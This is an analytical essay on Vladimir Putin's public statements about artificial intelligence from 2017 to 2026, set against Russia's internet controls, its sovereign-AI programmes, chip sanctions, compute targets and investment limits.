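On 21 November 2026, seven weeks after the Valdai session, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), by The Science Diplomat, reports that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. Such conferences decide by consensus, so Russia at least did not block the decision. That is consistent with Putin's call for rules, but Russia has not yet had to give anything up. Its support will be tested when the experts propose a limit that would affect weapons it wants to use.

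### Digital control inside Russia

Putin has warned about digital totalitarianism, while the Russian state has spent more than a decade building up its own control of the internet. Since 2012 it has kept a national register of banned websites. Laws passed in 2016 require telecoms companies to store the content of calls and messages for up to six months, and messaging services to give the FSB, the main security service, the means to decrypt users' messages. The "sovereign internet" law of 2019 required operators to install filtering equipment that the state regulator, Roskomnadzor, can control directly. Roskomnadzor used this equipment to slow down Twitter in 2021, and in 2022 it blocked Twitter, Facebook and Instagram.

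The controls tightened further in 2025. Roskomnadzor restricted calls on WhatsApp and Telegram in August. From September, new phones had to come with Max, the government's chosen national messaging service, and Russians could be fined for deliberately searching online for material on the state's list of extremist works. *Repressive pressure intensifies*, from Estonia's foreign intelligence service (Välisluureamet), predicted even harsher restrictions on independent online media in 2026 and described growing efforts to indoctrinate young people. Estonia sees Russia as its main threat, so its forecasts call for some caution, but the laws themselves are public.

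Max belongs to VK, which also runs Russia's most popular social network. Companies linked to state-controlled Gazprom have controlled VK since 2021. According to *The Great Russian Firewall*, a report by the Polish state-funded institute OSW, VK claims 92.5 million monthly users in Russia, about 64% of the population. Those users mostly want light entertainment, and 73% of them watch short clips such as celebrity parodies and animal videos. This is some way from a society in which algorithms make everyone think alike. The Russian state exerts its power over the internet more by blocking what people can see and tracing individuals.

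AI already helps with the tracing. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin, a Moscow protester, rode the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police found pictures of the protest online and arrested him in the metro a few days later. A court fined him for not notifying the authorities of his demonstration. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) the European Court of Human Rights concluded that the police had used facial recognition to identify and locate him, and that this had violated his rights to privacy and free expression.

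Russian officials defend the controls as protection. The sponsors of the 2019 law said Russia needed an internet that would keep working if foreign powers cut it off, and cited what they called the aggressive nature of the 2018 American cyber strategy. Roskomnadzor said criminals used calls on foreign messaging services for fraud and to recruit Russians for sabotage. These dangers are real. Phone fraud is widespread in Russia, Ukraine's services have recruited people there online, and since 2022 Western governments and companies have cut Russia off from services it relied on.

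But the defence covers only part of what the state does. The state can protect the country against a foreign shutdown with backup networks and domestic servers, without punishing people for their online searches. Glukhin did not threaten anyone's security. The authorities used algorithms to find him, a peaceful critic, which is closer to the society Putin warned about than to the digital sovereignty he recommended.

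## How do the Valdai remarks fit with Putin's other statements on AI?

Putin made his most quoted remark on AI on 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, during a televised "open lesson" in the Yaroslavl region. The organisers expected more than a million pupils to watch. The Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) reproduces his opening remarks, in which he told the pupils that some countries had far more people than Russia and others had better technology, so Russia could keep its sovereignty only by making "qualitatively new advances". He mentioned AI only later, in conversation with the pupils.

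*Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017) quotes Putin in RT's translation: "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." Putin had just said that AI would bring colossal opportunities and "threats that are difficult to predict". He then objected to anyone gaining a monopoly. GantNews, a local American news site, quoted him as not wanting AI in any single "pair of hands". He promised that if Russia took the lead, it would share its know-how with the world, as it already did with nuclear technology.

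That offer is less generous than it sounds, because Russia shares nuclear technology mainly by selling it. The Russian state company Rosatom is building a nuclear plant at Akkuyu in Turkey, which it will also own and run. A country that got its AI on such terms would depend on Russia in much the same way that Putin does not want Russia to depend on America.

Abroad, the one sentence became famous and the rest was mostly forgotten. Meyer noted that some "more excitable outlets" had turned it into a Russian plan to take over the world. Elon Musk responded to the news by writing that competition between countries for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), an American journal article, opens with the remark and credits Putin with moving AI to the forefront of international politics. This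 gives him too much credit, because his remark was only a prediction made to a group of teenagers, and China had published a plan two months earlier to lead the world in AI by 2030, with interim targets.

He repeated the prediction on 30 May 2019, at a meeting with officials and executives about AI, but this time he said that whoever secured a *monopoly* in AI would rule the world. The later version makes more sense, because a monopoly might let a country dictate to others, which a six-month lead mostly wouldn't. It also suits Russia better, because Russia is unlikely to come first but can still help prevent a monopoly by having its own AI.

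### AI Journey, 2019 to 2022

Since 2019 Putin has made most of his detailed statements on AI at AI Journey, a Moscow conference run by the state-controlled bank Sber and hosted by its chief executive, German Gref. Putin attends every year, according to Kommersant's *Путин выступил на пленарном заседании AI Journey в Москве* (2026). Sber has a commercial interest in what he says because it develops GigaChat, a Russian rival to ChatGPT.

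Putin spoke at an AI conference in November 2019, a month after he approved the national AI strategy by decree. The strategy ran to 2030 and aimed to put Russia among the world's leaders in AI. At the conference he proposed that companies and researchers write ethical rules for relations between people and AI, and Russian companies signed a voluntary code two years later. Several of the largest Russian companies founded an AI alliance at the same conference.

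TASS's *Artificial intelligence is not about hype* quotes him warning ministries, regions and state companies in December 2020 that whole countries had "slept through" technological breakthroughs and disappeared from history overnight. He compared the coming changes with the building of Russia's railways and with electrification in the 1920s and 1930s, and said they would go deeper than either. When a virtual assistant asked whether AI could become president, he said he hoped not, because a machine has no soul or conscience.

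In 2021 Putin asked the Valdai audience what would happen if machines came to think better than humans. Three weeks later he joined a discussion, moderated by Gref, on using AI to solve social problems (WTC Moscow (2021)). In 2022 he set the goal of mass adoption of AI in every part of the economy, social services and government within the decade. According to TASS's *Russia needs to mass implement AI in all areas this decade*, he expected AI to largely determine Russia's place in the world.

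### 2023 and 2024: Western models and Russian values

ChatGPT came out a week after the 2022 conference, and a year later Putin focused on Western chatbots. The Moscow Times' *Putin Says Russia Must Rival Dangerous Western AI* (2023) quotes him as saying that some Western search engines and generative models work in a "very selective, biased way" and sometimes simply "cancel" Russian culture. Meduza's *‘Cancellation in the digital space’* (2023) reports that he also called them xenophobic. He objected to the "Western ethics" in their training data, according to AP, and called foreign dominance of AI in Russia "unacceptable, dangerous and inadmissible".

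Putin had a point about training data, but his complaint covered two different issues: models that contain little information about Pushkin, and models whose answers contradict the Russian government about Ukraine.

BusinessWorld's *Putin says West cannot have monopoly on AI* (2023) reports that he also promised a new version of the national strategy "in the very near future". He signed it by decree in February 2024. Under its targets for 2030, Russian universities are to produce at least 15,500 AI specialists a year, up from about 3,000 in 2022, and 80% of workers are to have AI skills, up from 5%. The country's supercomputers are to reach a combined 1 exaflop (a billion billion calculations a second), up from 0.073.

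The 2024 speech is the most geopolitical of the series. In the Kremlin's *AI Journey international conference* (2024), Putin says that Russia needs its own research into the newest AI for the sake of its "worldview sovereignty", because the people who design algorithms build in their own values, history and national interests. He wants Russia to take part as an equal in the race for *strong AI*, meaning AI that surpasses humans in key activities. The headline of TASS's *Putin says 'strong AI' may appear soon* credits Putin with the prediction, though he had attributed it to a growing number of experts.

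He also offered technical help to countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America, and announced an alliance of AI associations from the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India and China. Another proposal, for an international session on the future of AI, led at least to a workshop with Russian and foreign scholars at HSE University in Moscow.

More of the money and organisation went into domestic research centres. According to HSE University's *HSE’S Achievements in AI Presented at AIJ*, the state supported six centres in a three-year programme that ended in 2024. Deputy prime minister Dmitry Chernyshenko then announced a new 2025 competition for centres that would work on large models and strong AI. A new project office called SAPFIR would oversee them.

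### 2025 and 2026: own models, then wider use

Putin told a conference in November 2025 that Russia must have a full range of its own generative AI. He described this as a matter of "national, technological and value-based sovereignty" (as translated in DZRH's *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force*). He said Russian specialists must train these models and fully control them "at all stages" (Euronews' *Putin welcomed by dancing robot* (2025)).

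Putin ordered the government and his own administration to set up a headquarters to run the AI industry and to prepare a national plan for adopting AI. The government already had an analytical centre for this under the digital ministry, but KKMP's *Establishment of a headquarters in Russia to lead the AI industry* (2025), a law firm's note, explains that it lacked the administrative resources. Six years after its first AI strategy, Russia therefore still had no body with the power to carry it out.

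Much of the rest was about electricity. Putin expected data centres' power use to more than triple during the decade (Xinhua's *Power use of data centers in Russia to more than triple* (2025)), and planned 38 new nuclear units in under two decades. He also planned to mass-produce small nuclear stations, some of them floating. Interfax's *Nuclear energy potential to enable expanding AI capacities in Russia* (2025) quotes him saying that Russia was "probably the only country" already building and using such plants, but China had a plant with two small reactors in commercial operation by the end of 2023. Russia's floating plant at Pevek, in the Arctic, produces about 70 megawatts, far less than the roughly 1,200 planned for OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas.

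On 26 November 2026, eight weeks after Valdai, Putin appeared with Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, and spoke mainly about using AI more widely. Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) quotes his fear that someone abroad "presses a button" and everything in Russia stops working. He wanted Russia to set its own requirements for the safety, quality and behaviour of its models. He also proposed updating the national strategy, though it is unclear from news reports whether 2036 is its current end date or the new one. Two years earlier, Chernyshenko had given 2030 as the end date.

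To fund sovereign AI, Putin also wanted companies and public bodies to adopt Russian models faster, because their demand would justify investment in better ones. RIA Novosti quotes him asking the government for further measures to speed up adoption, including laws. The business newspaper Vedomosti also lists proposals for public-private partnerships to build data centres quickly and for a smartphone screen where users choose an AI app. A choice screen would be fairly mild by recent Russian standards, provided that it included foreign apps.

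### Two venues, one argument?

| | Valdai plenary | AI Journey |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Foreign-policy experts, many from abroad | Officials, companies, developers and students, mostly Russian |
| Main theme | World order, with AI as one change among several | Building AI and using it across Russia |
| View of risk | People losing jobs, individuality or control; AI in war | Falling behind, foreign control and, by 2026, misuse |
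| View of the West | A declining power that resists equality | A technological rival that exports its values |
| What Putin promises | Russian help with new rules, with few details | Strategies, research centres, data centres and power stations |

Putin tends to focus on industrial policy at AI Journey and on geopolitics and moral warnings at Valdai, partly because the events have different formats. At Valdai he can face hours of questions, whereas at AI Journey in 2024 Gref introduced experts who described successful projects, and Putin thanked them. The first expert praised Moscow's AI services and offered two ideas for promoting the city.

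But some of Putin's remarks would have suited the other venue better. "Worldview sovereignty", the BRICS alliance and the attack on Western ethics came up at AI Journey, a technology conference, but would have suited Valdai. His 2024 Valdai answer about the labour shortage was industrial policy, and he returned to that shortage at AI Journey in 2026. Some arguments also appeared at AI Journey first. He said there in 2023 that banning AI was impossible, then repeated this at Valdai in 2024, where he also compared AI with nuclear energy.

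The moral warnings overlap too. At Valdai in 2026 Putin cited fears that algorithms would make everyone alike, and at AI Journey in November he warned that a model trained on foreign values "imperceptibly" passes them on to millions of people. The AI Journey warning, though, was only about foreign values.

He was just as untroubled by surveillance at home. In 2024 he told the AI Journey conference that robberies in Moscow had fallen by a factor of 10.5 and burglaries by a factor of almost 35 "precisely because of the use of artificial intelligence". He gave no starting year and no evidence that AI had caused the decline. Moscow's cameras had also helped police find Nikolay Glukhin, the peaceful protester with the cardboard figure.

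By 2026 even the difference over risk had shrunk. Putin told AI Journey in November that AI had reached a "qualitatively different level of autonomy" (RIA Novosti), that incidents involving it were rising sharply and that it could become an even more powerful weapon. But while at Valdai he had wanted timely rules in the interests of all humanity, at AI Journey he asked for protection of critical infrastructure and warned against "excessive prohibitions". These aims are compatible, but Putin has so far been much more specific about what he wants to build than about the limits he would accept.

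### Can Russia be among the leaders?

Putin's ambition for Russia in AI varies, sometimes within one speech. In 2024 he wanted the country to be an "equal" participant in the race for strong AI and also a world leader in creating and using AI.

The official case rests on people, homegrown models and energy. Putin said in 2026 that researchers from Russian companies, institutes and universities were among the most cited in the world. Mamrov (2026), in *Президент Казахстана выступил на конференции AI Journey 2026 в Москве*, reports for the state broadcaster that Tokayev told the same audience Russia's successes were obvious despite very difficult geopolitical conditions. Tokayev was Putin's guest, so his praise is weak evidence. Sber's first deputy chief executive, Alexander Vedyakhin, has compared the countries with their own large language models, including Russia, to a new nuclear club.

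The official case has some merit on talent. HSE University reports that Russian pupils won six gold medals, one silver and one bronze in the individual contest of an international AI olympiad with entrants from 61 countries. Keeping such people is harder. The digital minister told parliament that about 100,000 IT specialists, roughly a tenth of the workforce, had left in 2022 and not returned. Yandex's Dutch parent company sold its Russian business in 2024 but kept an AI computing business abroad with about 1,300 staff. That business, called Nebius, signed a contract with Microsoft worth at least $17 billion in September 2025.

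Russia has capable models of its own. In November 2025 Sber released a preview of GigaChat Ultra, which has about 700 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Sber trained it from scratch, though its design is close to that of China's DeepSeek-V3. Yandex instead started training YandexGPT 5 Pro from a version of Qwen, a model published by the Chinese company Alibaba, and T-Bank also built its T-Pro models on Qwen.

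This is sensible engineering, and it protects against a shutdown from abroad, because Alibaba can't switch off a copy that Yandex runs on its own servers. But it doesn't meet Putin's requirement that Russians control every stage. If values pass imperceptibly from training data to users, some of the values in these models came from China.

Chips are a bigger problem. The United States and its allies have restricted sales of advanced chips to Russia since 2022, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped making Russian-designed processors that year. Russian factories mass-produce chips at about 90 nanometres, a measure of how finely they can print circuits, while Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, belongs to the 4-nanometre generation. In 2025 a Russian centre finished the country's first domestic lithography machine, which prints at 350 nanometres, a level leading manufacturers reached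 in the mid-1990s.

Advanced chips still reach Russia despite sanctions. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia in five months. If each server held its full eight AI chips, the shipments included almost 9,000 chips. Such a supply can keep a national chatbot running, but it is expensive, and a government can cut it off. Russia's military also depends on foreign hardware. Ukraine's military intelligence found an Nvidia module in the V2U, a Russian drone that picks its own targets.

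Russia would need about 26,000 H100 chips to meet the strategy's 2030 target for computing power, about a quarter of the 100,000 that Musk's American company xAI had in a single data centre by the end of 2024. This estimate is based on the score of a Microsoft machine in the Top500, the standard ranking of supercomputers. The target probably uses the same test as the ranking, because the strategy's 2022 baseline of 0.073 exaflops matches the Top500 total for Russian machines.

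Independent assessments put Russia well behind. GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West's “AI monopoly”* cited a Stanford count of significant machine learning systems with 16 from the United States, eight from the United Kingdom, three from China and one from Russia. It also argued that the state had favoured Sber and sidelined Yandex out of distrust. That argument is now dated, since Putin praised Yandex's models by name in 2024 and saw its Alice AI at the 2025 exhibition (Nuclear Engineering International's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia's AI ambitions* (2025)). Russia still trails, however. Stanford's count for 2024 included 40 notable American models, 15 Chinese ones and none from Russia. The British company Tortoise Media ranked Russia 31st of 83 countries in its AI index that year, behind India and Brazil. Such indexes are a fair guide to civilian AI but miss most military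 work, where Russia has more recent experience of war than nearly any other country.

Lack of money may be the hardest constraint to remove. Private investors put about $109 billion into American AI companies in 2024, by Stanford's estimate. Russian companies have largely lost access to Western capital, and when Putin spoke in November 2025, the central bank's main interest rate was 16.5%, which made borrowing to build a data centre very expensive.

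In 2026 Putin said that the most advanced models were becoming ever more expensive, that their commercial success was probably not guaranteed, and that banks lending to such projects were taking a risk. He also said that having the latest generation of AI did not guarantee technological superiority. This view is reasonable, and it is convenient for a country that can't afford the latest generation. It differs sharply from his earlier statement to schoolchildren that the leader in AI would rule the world.
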